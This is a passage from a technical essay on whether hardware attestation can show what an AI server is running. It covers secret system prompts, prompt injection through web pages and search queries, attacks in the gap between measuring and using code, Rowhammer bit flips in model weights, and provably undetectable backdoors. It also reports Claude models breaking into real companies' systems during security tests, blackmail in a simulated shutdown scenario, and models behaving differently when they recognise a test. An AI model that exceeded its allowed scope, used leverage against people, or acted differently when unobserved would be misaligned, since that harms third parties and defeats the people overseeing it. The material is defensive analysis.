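At 8 and 4 bits these rates hardly changed, but individual answers can change even when the overall rate is stable. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's refusal rate fell only from 35.6% to 33.4%, yet the model complied with a fifth of the requests it had previously refused. In Private Processing, changing the cache setting should change the measurement if the setting is in the container's configuration, which Meta measures together with the container. A provider that measures only the weights would give its users no sign of the change.

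### A prompt that is hashed but secret

Outsiders can tell from the log that Meta registered a system prompt for Private Processing, and when, but they cannot read the prompt.

This still prevents Meta from quietly using an unregistered prompt, provided the measured software does its checks properly. It also makes it harder for Meta to misstate later which prompt it used. Nobody knows how to write a second prompt with the same hash, so if a court asked for the prompt in use on a certain day and Meta handed over a milder one, the mismatch would show. This guarantee depends on Cloudflare preserving the log. Trail of Bits also found that Meta's hashes of multi-file packages omit the file names, which weakens the guarantee.

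The hash also helps people who test the system from outside. WhatsApp users can turn on reports that record their requests, the responses and the attestation details, including digests of shared data that the server loaded. If two users' digests differ, their servers loaded different data. A researcher who sends test questions through the app could use the digests to group results from servers that loaded the same data, and to tell when the data has changed and the tests need repeating.

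Outsiders can't learn from the hash what the prompt tells the model to do. The prompt might tell it to treat medical questions cautiously, to avoid criticizing Meta, or to keep summaries under 50 words. They also can't tell how much changed between two versions, since correcting a typo and deleting every safety instruction both produce an unrelated hash. Nor can they tell whether the prompt emphasizes refusing or answering, the distinction used in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study.

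If someone got the model to repeat its secret prompt, they could confirm that the text was genuine by hashing it and finding a match in the log. Failing to find a match would prove little, because the model might have altered a word, or Meta might have hashed the prompt together with other files.

xAI published its prompts, but outsiders could not verify that its servers used them. Meta's Private Processing lets outsiders verify that it uses a registered prompt, without letting them read it. If Grok had run on a system like Meta's in May 2025, the person who changed the prompt would have had to register the new version, or no phone would have connected. Someone able to get around the review process might have managed to register it too. The log would then have contained a new hash from the early hours of May 14, with nothing to distinguish it from a routine update.

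Measuring a prompt file is not enough if a program can add text to it. In the July incident, the harmful instructions came from code that helped assemble the prompt. Private Processing also measures its orchestrator's code, so researchers who inspect that code could look for such additions, but they would still lack the prompt's main text.

Publishing the prompt and logging its hash would solve both problems, and Meta could do this without new technology. As of November 2025, few companies published their prompts. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI published its prompts and that Anthropic published those for its Claude apps, but without the descriptions of the tools the model could use. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published none for their leading systems. Users extract unpublished prompts anyway, and a safeguard that works only while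 its wording is secret is weak, so a company has little reason to withhold a prompt for fear that publishing it will help people get around it.

### Text that arrives after the check

Even if Meta published everything it logs, nobody could compute reference values for users' messages, web pages and tool results, because they don't exist yet when the server starts.

Such text can cause problems without any attacker. Later in July 2025, xAI explained another incident in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Grok 4 has no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought about a subject, it searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said. xAI responded by editing the prompts.

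In a prompt injection attack, somebody hides instructions in text that the model will read, such as a sentence on a web page telling any AI assistant to forward the user's emails. The model receives the page and the user's request as one stream of text and may follow the wrong instructions. AgentDojo, a standard test, measures how often such attacks succeed against models that use tools. xAI reported a success rate of 2% for Grok 4 in August 2025, but xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) gives 33% for a newer model. The test conditions may have differed, but the second figure shows that such attacks can still succeed.

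Prompt injection has no effect on attestation. The phone checks the server before it sends the message, so the result cannot depend on what the message or a later web page contains. Checking again during the attack would not detect the injection either, because the attacker hasn't changed the program, the weights or the system prompt, and the model is continuing the text in front of it as it always does.

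Meta's threat model includes prompt injection. Meta says features built on Private Processing share no data with anyone else, so an attack cannot expose messages to outsiders. That restriction doesn't cover attacks that mislead the user. For example, someone in a group chat could write a message designed to make the model leave a canceled meeting out of its summary, and no data would have to leave the server.

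The answer also fits poorly with the optional web search that Meta describes later in the same paper. When a question needs current information, a model in the TEE writes a search query based on the user's prompt and the conversation. The query goes in readable form to Meta's ordinary servers, which pass it to a search company. A malicious instruction in the conversation, or in a web page returned by an earlier search, might cause the model to put private details into a query. Those details would reach Meta and the search company, though not necessarily the attacker.

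Meta allows at most five queries of 100 characters per prompt, partly to limit the damage from prompt injection. It also sends queries without the user's identity, shows users every query, and lets them turn the feature off. Five queries can still carry 500 characters, enough for a home address and a diagnosis. If measured code enforces the limit, it applies regardless of any instructions on a web page. Researchers can check that code, but they have no comparable way to check that the model will ignore those instructions.

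## Load-time and runtime attestation

Prompt injection does not change the program or the weights, but an attacker who breaks into the server can. If the attacker changes them after the machine has measured them, the attestation still passes, even though the machine no longer meets the third premise, that it is running what it measured.

Most attestation in TEEs is load-time attestation, which reports what a machine loaded, as it was when it was loaded. Runtime attestation reports some aspect of the execution that follows, such as changes to memory or the path the processor took through the code.

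### One changed bit in a login program

Engineers call the interval between measuring something and relying on it a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. *TOCTOU, Traps, and Trusted Computing* (Bratus, D'Cunha and colleagues, 2008) showed how an attacker can exploit this gap on a PC with a security chip. The chip's registers reflect the code as it was when the machine measured it, so an attestation signed later does not reflect changes made in between.

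They targeted a small login program. After the machine had measured and loaded it, they changed one instruction in the password check from "jump if equal" to "jump if not equal". The codes for these instructions, 0x74 and 0x75, differ by one bit. The program then let in anyone who typed a wrong password. Afterwards they restored the original instruction.

| Step | What happens | Program in memory | Register |
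|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | The machine hashes the program | Not yet loaded | Original |
| Load | The program starts | Original | Original |
| Change | The attacker alters one bit | Altered | Original |
| Use | A wrong password works | Altered | Original |
| Attest | The attacker restores the bit and the chip signs | Original | Original |

A nonce doesn't help here. It shows that the signature is new, but the chip is still signing the old measurement. Measuring the program again at the last step wouldn't help either, since by then the program is back to normal.

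Bratus and colleagues made the change with a kernel module, which stood in for an attacker who had found a bug in the operating system. The same method defeats sealing, in which a security chip releases a secret key only when its registers hold the right values. The registers still hold those values after the change, so the altered program gets the key. A company that releases its model's decryption key to any server that passes attestation runs the same risk.

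Bratus and colleagues proposed having the processor's memory hardware intercept any write that could affect measured memory and notify the security chip. Watching only the program's own addresses would miss an attacker who changes the tables that map those addresses to physical memory. Modifying a processor was too large a task, so they built a prototype in a hypervisor.

### Malware that erases itself

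The restored login program is an example of a general problem, which De Oliveira Nunes, Rattanavipanon and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, defined as a game between a verifier and an attacker:

1. The verifier picks a starting time, t0.
2. The attacker gets full control of the device's software and can run its attestation routine at will.
3. At a later time, t1, the verifier sends a new challenge, which works like a nonce.
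4. The attacker wins if the verifier accepts the reply although the program memory was wrong at some time in between.

With M for the contents that the verifier expects, the attacker wins if:

`the verifier accepts the reply as showing M`
`AND memory(t) ≠ M for some time t from t0 to t1`

An attestation scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power has more than a negligible chance of winning.

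Ordinary attestation fails this test. Suppose malware on an electricity meter reports false readings for a month. The verifier's request reaches the meter over a network, so the malware can detect it, restore the original program and erase itself before the attestation routine runs.

Checking more often is expensive. To catch every visit, the device has to check itself at intervals shorter than the fastest possible visit. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues worked through a case in which that visit takes a million processor cycles. On the small devices they studied, attesting 4 kilobytes of memory takes 3.6 million cycles, or about half a second. The share of time left for the device's real work is then at most:

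`1 / (1 + 3.6) ≈ 22%`

RATA adds a small circuit that detects every write to program memory and records the time of the latest one. Software can't alter this record, and the signed reply covers it. The verifier compares the recorded time with the time of the last update it authorized. Malware can't erase itself unnoticed, because erasing is also a write.

This version needs a reliable clock, which many cheap devices lack. A second version records one of the verifier's challenges instead of a time. Suppose the verifier sends challenge 71 on Monday and the device stores it. If Tuesday's reply to challenge 82 still contains 71, nobody has changed the program since Monday's check. If somebody has changed it, even briefly, the circuit replaces 71 with 82 at Tuesday's check. An attacker could cheat by sending the device an old challenge, so the device has to authenticate each request, and the verifier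 must never reuse a challenge.

The version with a clock adds about 1.4% to the circuitry, and the other adds under 5%. If the record shows no change since the last full check, the device only needs to attest the 32-byte record, which is about ten times faster than attesting 4 kilobytes.

The idea doesn't transfer easily to AI servers. It needs new hardware, and De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues designed it for microcontrollers with about 64 kilobytes of addressable memory. The game also covers only program memory, which is reasonable for devices that can't execute anything stored elsewhere. A language model's weights are data, so an attacker could rewrite all of them without breaking the rule unless the designer placed them in the attested region.

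### What a TEE protects after startup

A TEE closes part of the gap by preventing outsiders from making changes, though it doesn't record changes. If the login program ran inside an SEV-SNP virtual machine, an attacker in the hypervisor could not change its instructions. An attacker in the virtual machine's own kernel still could, because the protection separates the virtual machine from its host but doesn't separate the parts of the virtual machine from each other.

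Private Processing also limits what can change after startup. The server loads each service container only once, at boot, so Meta has to restart the virtual machine to load a different version. Meta says this avoids time-of-check to time-of-use concerns when measuring these services. That is true for replacing a container, but the restriction doesn't stop an attacker from exploiting a bug in a container that is already running.

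Such a bug could be a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than it can hold and overwrites whatever comes next. An attacker may be able to take control of the program by sending it a carefully written message. If the attacker then gains full control of the virtual machine, they can request new reports from AMD's Secure Processor. Each report will have a valid signature, the phone's nonce, the approved launch digest and any connection key the attacker chooses.

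A new report for each session carries a new key and a recent revocation list, but its launch digest still dates from startup. Meta therefore overstates the benefit when it says in its white paper that creating these reports lets clients maintain trust in the servers "at all times". Restarting does more to limit a break-in, because a new virtual machine starts from measured software and keeps nothing from the old one's memory. Meta says it restarts all of these machines regularly, but doesn't say how often.

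The channel for refreshed files, such as the revocation list, stays open, so the host can send data to a server long after the server was measured. If the software that validates these files has a bug, a malicious host can send a malformed file at any time while the server is running, and the launch digest will not change.

The host can also withhold a new revocation list. Because the signatures expire after 24 hours, this could delay the withdrawal of faulty software by up to about a day. The host can't extend the delay by turning back the clock, because the virtual machine gets the time from an authenticated source at boot and then uses a counter that the hypervisor cannot influence. This part of the design limits the delay well, because the phone can reject a stale list without any information about what happened on the server.

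Files that a program accepts by design can also be dangerous. Hess and colleagues found that Private Processing loaded models from Python pickle files, which can run code when a program opens them. A server could have checked such a file's hash correctly and then run malicious code from it. Meta's current file format prevents this.

### Registers that software can extend later

Some TEEs have extend-only registers, like those of a security chip, for recording what a virtual machine loads after launch. Rezabek and colleagues compared what three designs offer in the March 2026 version of their paper:

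| What the register covers | Intel TDX | Arm CCA | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial firmware image | One launch register | One launch register | Launch digest |
| Firmware data and settings | Runtime register 0 | Runtime register 0 | None |
| Kernel and boot settings | Runtime register 1 | Runtime register 1 | None |
| Applications | Runtime register 2 | Runtime register 2 | None |
| Reserved | Runtime register 3 | Runtime register 3 | None |

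Arm CCA is Arm's design for confidential virtual machines, and Rezabek and colleagues knew of no commodity hardware that supported it. The Linux kernel already provides a common interface for Intel's and Arm's runtime registers. On AMD's chips, developers can still include the kernel in the attestation through measured direct boot. To measure files loaded later, they can use the confidential virtual machine to run a virtual security chip, which provides similar registers in software.

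Private Processing instead relies on its attestation agent to list files loaded later in the signed bundle, which works as long as the agent hasn't been compromised. If an attacker takes over the agent after it has loaded a malicious file, the attacker can make it leave that file out of the next bundle. With an extend-only register, the attacker could add false entries but couldn't remove the entry for the malicious file.

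The advantage disappears if nothing measured the malicious code. Software has to extend the register, normally just before it loads a file. An attacker who enters through a buffer overflow doesn't load a file in the normal way, so the register stays the same. Runtime registers therefore provide load-time attestation for whatever is loaded later, but they do not monitor execution.

### Following the path through the code

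Some attacks use only the code already in a program. An attacker can use a buffer overflow to change several return addresses, which tell the processor where to continue when a function finishes, and so string together fragments of the program's code into something harmful. The instructions themselves don't change, so even hashing the program during the attack would show nothing wrong.

Control-flow attestation is meant to detect this. *SoK: Runtime Integrity* (Ammar, Caulfield and De Oliveira Nunes, 2025) describes the usual procedure. The verifier sends a challenge and asks the device to perform some operation. A trusted component on the device records which jumps the program makes during the operation, then signs the record together with the challenge and a measurement of the program. The verifier compares the record with a map of the program's legitimate jumps. A related defense, control-flow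 integrity, uses such a map on the device to block illegitimate jumps as they happen.

How much the verifier can learn depends on the form of the record. Caulfield, Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes (2024), in *On the Verification of Control Flow Attestation Evidence*, compared three forms:

| Evidence | What the device sends | What the verifier can learn about an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | One digest that accumulates every jump | That the path was illegitimate, but not what it was |
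| Full log | The destination of every jump | Which jump the attacker corrupted and where it went |
| Mixture | A log of forward jumps and a digest of returns | If the attacker corrupted a return, that this happened, but not which one |

The single digest records jumps the way the register in a measured boot records components. It is small, but the verifier has to work out which path produced it. A program with 40 independent two-way branches has 2^40 possible paths, or about a trillion. A full log avoids this search but can quickly fill a small device's storage. Caulfield and colleagues used full logs in a tool that finds the instruction responsible for an attack and writes a patch for it without the source code.

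Most of this work concerns small embedded devices, but *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) applied it to TEEs, running the monitored program in one TEE and a checker in another on the same machine. Each time the program hands control to the outside, the system reads processor counters, such as the number of instructions executed and branches taken. The checker looks for a legitimate path through the program that would produce those counts. The program can't pass any data out until the checker finds one, so an attacker who has taken over the program can't leak secrets.

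The prototype ran on a small RISC-V computer, not on AMD or Intel servers. It never rejects a legitimate path, but it detected few attacks in long or complex stretches of code. Pott and colleagues could improve detection by adding measurement points, but this would reduce speed.

Even a complete log misses some attacks. In a data-only attack, the attacker changes a value, but the program still follows a path that its map allows. For example, the attacker might change a variable that records whether a user has permission to read a file. The program then takes the same path as it would for an authorized user. A bug that only lets an attacker read memory may not change the path either, and it could be the worst kind of bug in a system built to keep messages private.

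### The same path for harmless and harmful answers

For a language model, the path through the code says even less about behavior. In simplified form, a program that generates an answer does this:

`repeat:`
`    for each layer of the model:`
`        x = layer(x, weights)`
`    next token = sample(x)`
`until the model ends its answer or reaches the length limit`

Here x holds the intermediate results. In a model with 32 layers, the program runs the inner step 6,400 times to produce a 200-token answer, whether the answer is a bread recipe or instructions for making a poison. The difference is in the numbers, which a control-flow log doesn't record, so if the two answers have the same length, their logs will be nearly identical.

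None of these control-flow systems targets language models, so this is a prediction from how such programs work, not from experiments. A log could show some small differences. Refusals are often shorter than full answers, and some models send each token through only part of the network, which part possibly depending on the subject. But a verifier would have to learn which patterns go with harmful answers, and examining the text would be easier and more reliable.

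The log from *HPCCFA* would contain even less. Its checker accepts any number of loop iterations, so it wouldn't distinguish a 20-token refusal from a 2,000-token answer.

Control-flow attestation could be more useful for the code around a model, especially in an AI agent, where a model repeatedly chooses and uses tools. The model's choices are usually carried out by ordinary code, which has meaningful branches. For example, a log could show that the program ran a permission check before making a payment, or that an attacker skipped the check by corrupting a return address.

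The log still wouldn't show whether the payment was appropriate, because the program follows the same path whether it pays a supplier or a thief. Only the account number differs. Data-flow attestation, an extension of the method, also records inputs and can record outputs. A verifier could then see the account number, but would need some other way to decide whether it was the right one.

### Weights that change in memory

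A control-flow log also looks normal if the program is intact but the weights have changed. Weights can change without anyone writing to them. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge, in cells arranged in rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses some rows so rapidly that charge leaks from cells in neighboring rows, flipping some of their bits.

Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, demonstrated this on a separate graphics card for the first time, using NVIDIA's A6000. They found only eight bits that would flip in the four sections of memory they tested, but one bit was enough to ruin a model. The models stored each weight as a 16-bit number:

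`weight = ± (1 + fraction) × 2^(exponent − 15)`

The highest of the exponent's five bits adds 16 to the exponent when it is 1. In a small weight this bit is 0. Flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.02 becomes about 1,311.

The researchers tried up to 50 positions for the flipped bit in each of five image-recognition models and reported the worst result. Average accuracy fell from 71.3% to 0.08%, no better than guessing among the test's thousand categories. It took eight attempts on average to remove more than 99% of a model's accuracy. When the flipped bit was in the fraction instead of the exponent, average accuracy fell by only 0.02 percentage points.

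A load-time hash can't reveal any of this, because the weights were correct when the machine hashed them. Checking each block as it comes off the disk, as Tinfoil does, can't detect changes that happen once the weights are in the GPU's memory. Even RATA's circuit would miss a Rowhammer flip, because the circuit detects writes and the flip happens without a write to the affected cell. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues exclude hardware faults from their threat model.

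Later attacks flip far more bits. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare their own results on the A6000 with those of *GPUHammer* and three other attacks, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer:

| Attack | Flipped bits per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 16 |
| GeForge | 18 |
| GPUBreach | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | 758 |
| GPUThor | 114,488 |

These figures are for memory without error correction. NVIDIA recommends error correction as the main defense. On these cards, it can repair one flipped bit in each 16-byte block and detect two. Three flips in the same block can cause a silent error, where the program goes on using wrong data without warning. With error correction on, *GPUThor* caused about one detected but uncorrectable error per hour on the A6000. Each one stopped every program on the GPU and forced a reset. The researchers also found one silent error.

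People will soon notice if a model loses nearly all its accuracy, but a few carefully chosen bit flips might leave it fluent and change what it will do. *PrisonBreak*, a 2025 paper that *GPUThor* cites, describes jailbreaking language models with at most 25 targeted flips. A model with 8 billion 16-bit weights has 128 billion bits, so 25 flips would change about one bit in five billion. *Targeted Bit-Flip Attacks on LLM-Based Agents* (2026) extends the idea to agents. It identifies two ways to attack a model that works in several stages, and reports that its method consistently outperformed earlier ones.

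There is less evidence of a threat to confidential GPUs. The attack on model weights in *GPUHammer* requires the attacker to run code on the same GPU as the victim, and both parties' data to be in the same section of memory. NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks that attack by assigning the whole GPU to one virtual machine, though the researchers left other attacks on confidential GPUs for future work. Private Processing uses H100 GPUs, which have high-bandwidth memory. *GPUHammer* found no bit flips in an A100 with this type of memory, and *GPUThor* found none in the GPUs it tested with high-bandwidth memory. Newer high-bandwidth memory has its own error correction, which can repair single flips and so hide them from researchers.

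Meta's white paper acknowledges that the H100's high-bandwidth memory is not encrypted and could be open to tampering by someone with physical access. Meta relies partly on the chip's packaging and the memory's speed to make this difficult.

Operators can look for signs of corruption while a server is running. GPUs count the errors they correct, and a sudden increase could reveal an attack. But *GPUThor* found that the counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. A silent error also doesn't trigger the GPU's mechanism for replacing damaged memory rows, so operators wouldn't see that warning sign.

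More directly, the measured server program could hash the weights again in the GPU's memory and include the result in its next attestation. At a hypothetical 5 gigabytes per second, hashing a 100-gigabyte model would take 20 seconds. Doing this every hour would take up about 0.6% of the server's time if it paused its other work. An accidental bit flip would normally still be there at the next check, so the server would find it within an hour, although users might receive bad answers in the meantime. An attacker who could restore the original bits before each check would escape detection, as in the login program.

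## Why known weights do not mean known behavior

If the first three premises hold, a user knows exactly which weights, system prompt and code will produce the answer. The fourth premise, that somebody knows how this system behaves, must still be established, which is much harder for a language model than for ordinary software.

### Where a program's hash can lead

With a reproducible build, people can trace a program's hash to source code they can read. For a few programs, they can also trace it to a mathematical proof. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel from 2009. Its developers wrote a precise specification of what the kernel should do, then proved that the C code meets it, using software that checked every step. This took 20 person-years for 8,700 lines of code (Kleppmann, 2025, *Prediction*). Later work extended the proof to the compiled kernel on some processors,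 which is what an attestation would measure. A verifier who recognizes that kernel's hash can conclude that it has no buffer overflows, provided the hardware works as the proof assumes.

AI has made such proofs much easier to produce. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with Theorem, a formal verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs run to 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026). Nobody has to read them because, as Kleppmann explains, a small checking program rejects any invalid proof, even if the AI that wrote it is unreliable.

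EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover 239 entry points, where test programs feed data into the libraries. They show that, for inputs under 64 megabytes on a modeled Linux computer with a RISC-V processor, the programs exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check the programmer wrote into the code). Private Processing uses AMD processors, so the same library compiled for its servers would have a different hash and need its own proof. That proof would be worth having because it would rule out some of the bugs that could let an attacker take over a server after startup.

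A proof still covers only what somebody thought to specify. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*, a post from a company that sells verification, that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to choosing the specification and the assumptions. Little of that work has been done for language models.

### No specification for a good answer

Compare the property that Claude proved for the libraries with the one a user of a chatbot would want:

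`for every input x under 64 MB: program(x) exits without a crash or memory error`
`for every conversation x: answer(x) is acceptable`

Nobody has defined "acceptable" output in a form that a computer could check, the way it can check for a memory error, so there is no precise claim to prove. The same sentence about a drug dose may be right for an adult and dangerous for a child, and people disagree about what a model should say about politics or suicide.

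It is possible to prove things about how some neural networks behave. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network had about 300 neurons and took in a few numbers, such as distance and speed. The researchers could write down a requirement like "if the other aircraft is far away, don't advise a sharp turn." Language models are vastly larger, and even with unlimited computing power, someone would still have to write down the requirement before anything could be proved.

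Proofs about the surrounding code don't show how the model will behave either. The server program converts the user's text to numbers and multiplies them by the weights. A proof that it does this without error holds for any weights it loads, including those of a medical chatbot trained on wrong doses.

A model's weights are much harder to interpret than a program's source code. In source code, a programmer can find the line that checks a password and see what happens when the check fails. A model's file has no such lines because it consists of billions of numbers that training adjusted together to produce better outputs. Interpretability researchers try to work out what these numbers do. They have connected some patterns of internal activity to particular concepts, but no method gives a complete account of what a large model will do.

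### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some behaviors in a model may stay hidden no matter how good the tests become. A backdoor is a planted behavior that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked whether a customer could always detect one. For example, a bank might hire an outside company to train a model for loan decisions. A dishonest company could plant a backdoor that lets it reverse a decision by slightly changing the application.

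They call a backdoor undetectable if, for every efficient test D:

`| Pr[D(honest model) = 1] − Pr[D(backdoored model) = 1] | is negligible`

Here D outputs 1 when it suspects a backdoor. "Efficient" means that D's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security setting, such as the length of a cryptographic key. "Negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than any such power grows. A test with a negligible difference is practically no better than a coin toss.

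Goldwasser and colleagues proved two main results, which depend on what the tester can see:

| What the tester has | Models covered | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Only the model's answers | Any classifier | Secure digital signatures exist |
| The weights and the training data | Networks trained by certain simple methods that use random features | Certain mathematical problems, such as one related to lattice cryptography, are hard |

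In the first case, finding an input that triggers the backdoor is as hard as forging a digital signature, so no feasible number of test questions will find one. Someone with access to the weights might still notice the parts added for the backdoor. In the second case, the attacker changes only the random numbers used in training, and the resulting weights look like those of a model trained without tampering.

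These results show that such backdoors can exist, not that any company has planted one, and the second result doesn't cover the large networks behind chatbots. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to more general networks, but it assumed that the developer first scrambles the network with a powerful form of cryptography. Cruder backdoors are easier to find. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger, Denison and colleagues (2024) trained language models to misbehave on a cue, and the behavior survived standard safety training, but researchers at Anthropic later detected those backdoors with simple measurements of the models' internal activity.

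For Private Processing, the first result is the one that matters to most outsiders, because they can query Meta's models but not inspect the weights. A model that already had a backdoor when Meta logged it would pass every check.

A defender may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, showed how this can work when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical pattern. Suppose the correct answer is always three times the input, so the answer for 7 is 21, but a backdoored model answers 1,000 for that input. The defender never asks about 7. Instead, the defender picks a random number, say 5, and asks about 12 and 5:

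`answer(7 + 5) − answer(5) = 36 − 15 = 21`

If the model is wrong on 1% of inputs and both queries are effectively random, this method fails at most 2% of the time. The defender repeats it with new random numbers and takes the most common result. The attacker can't prepare for this, because the trigger never reaches the model.

The method relies on a pattern in the correct answers and needs no access to the weights. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues proved versions for answers that are close to linear functions, polynomials, or functions dominated by a few simple waves. No known formula connects the right reply to one medical question with the right replies to two random ones, so removing a backdoor this way is not yet a usable defense for chatbots.

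### Intrusions by unaltered models

A model can also cause harm without a backdoor or an attacker. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic (2026) examined four cases in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during tests. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a piece of secret data. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open.

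| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used leaked credentials to enter a security company's database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into a third party's system, and stopped when it recognized a real company | Other competitors' targets in a replica of the internet |
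| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, downloaded user records and deleted an account | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's machine after trying and failing to abort the task | Part of the exercise |

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar incident. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), its security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems on July 28. Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says the incident caused no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5 went beyond the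 test's scope in nine of 43 runs. Here the testers had switched on internet access deliberately and switched off the usual cybersecurity safeguards.

None of these reports describes the use of attestation or attributes the attacks to altered weights. If the test machines had used it, a check of the weights would have found no alteration, because these were the models that Anthropic had trained.

Anthropic had the weights, the training records and full transcripts of the models' written reasoning, and still could not fully explain why the models attacked. In July it suggested that they believed their targets were simulated. By September it had concluded that this was too strong, because it rested on what the models had written about their own beliefs. Context also changed how a model with identical weights judged the evidence. Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of each action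 in its incident, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to be signs of a real system. During the incident, Mythos 5 had clearly drawn that conclusion after only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity with a tool that turns it into short written descriptions. Of 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to the environment as simulated, 44 came with a description that suggested the environment was real. Because the tool sometimes produces false details, Anthropic called this evidence only weakly suggestive that the model's statements didn't match its internal state. A customer who has only a hash can't settle a question that the developer couldn't settle with these tools.

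A model's answers about an action also don't reliably predict whether it will take that action. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) restarted the model from a point shortly before its attack on the software project, this time in a simulation. Long tasks exceed what a model can read at once, so the software running it periodically replaces the earlier record with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

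Small differences in timing also changed Mythos 5's behavior. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder came right before its next action, but in only 40% when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. To know how these weights behave, an evaluator would have to test them after thousands of different histories.

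### Models that notice the test

Anthropic's pre-release audits of its models gave no warning of misconduct this severe. Anthropic had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with no permitted solution and mixed signs of whether it was real or simulated. An evaluator can add such a test once someone has thought of it. A model may also recognize that it is being tested and behave differently, which is a harder problem.

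Models are fairly good at recognizing tests. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models a mixture of transcripts from tests and from real use. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. Humans scored 0.92.

In a simulated scenario from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues, 2025), Claude Opus 4 learned that a company executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. The researchers didn't control which runs fell into which group, so the stated belief may not have caused the whole difference.

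If it did, the effect on an evaluator's results could be serious. Suppose a model recognizes nine tests out of ten and never suspects a test in real use. The evaluator would measure:

`0.9 × 6.5% + 0.1 × 55.1% ≈ 11.4%`

The real rate in the same situation would be 55.1%, almost five times higher.

The 2026 incidents complicate this, because Mythos 5 behaved worse when it treated its surroundings as fake. When Anthropic recreated the exercise in a simulation, Mythos 5's reasoning treated either the whole environment or the people in it as fake in every run where it did something severely harmful. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested has a reason to behave well, but one that thinks its victims are imaginary may see no reason to hold back. A test can therefore make a model look safer or more dangerous than it would be in use.

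Across 100 simulated exercises, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how often models suspected that their alignment was being tested or that the results they saw were fabricated. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside target in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. The researchers could not tell how much of the newer Claude models' improvement came from better conduct and how much from better recognition of tests. Mythos 5 considered in its reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Claude models did so much more often. GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret for the opposite reason, because in 89% of runs it correctly stated that the results it was seeing were fabricated.

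A test that finds no bad behavior is open to the same doubt. UK AISI found that neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that the models behaved differently because they detected that they were being tested.

Anthropic and the AISI researchers both recreated attacks like those in the incidents, so their results show how far two tests of the same models can diverge:

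| Model | Järviniemi and colleagues: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic: at least one severely harmful act |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | 82% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | 31% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | 33% |

The figures don't contradict each other, since Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, such as creating a fake identity or deceiving someone, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke misconduct. But each column published alone would give a very different impression of Mythos 5.1, and neither gives the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic warns against relying on its absolute rates.

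### What a fixed identity adds to testing

Defenders of attestation reasonably reply that although nobody can learn a model's behavior from a hash, people can learn it gradually from tests and experience, as they learn the side effects of a drug. That works only if the model stays the same, which attestation can check. If a provider can change the model without notice, last month's results may not apply to the current one.

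Some simple statistics show what this is worth. If a model gives harmful answers to a share p of requests, the chance that n independent tests all come back clean is (1 − p)^n. For clean results to have at least a 5% chance:

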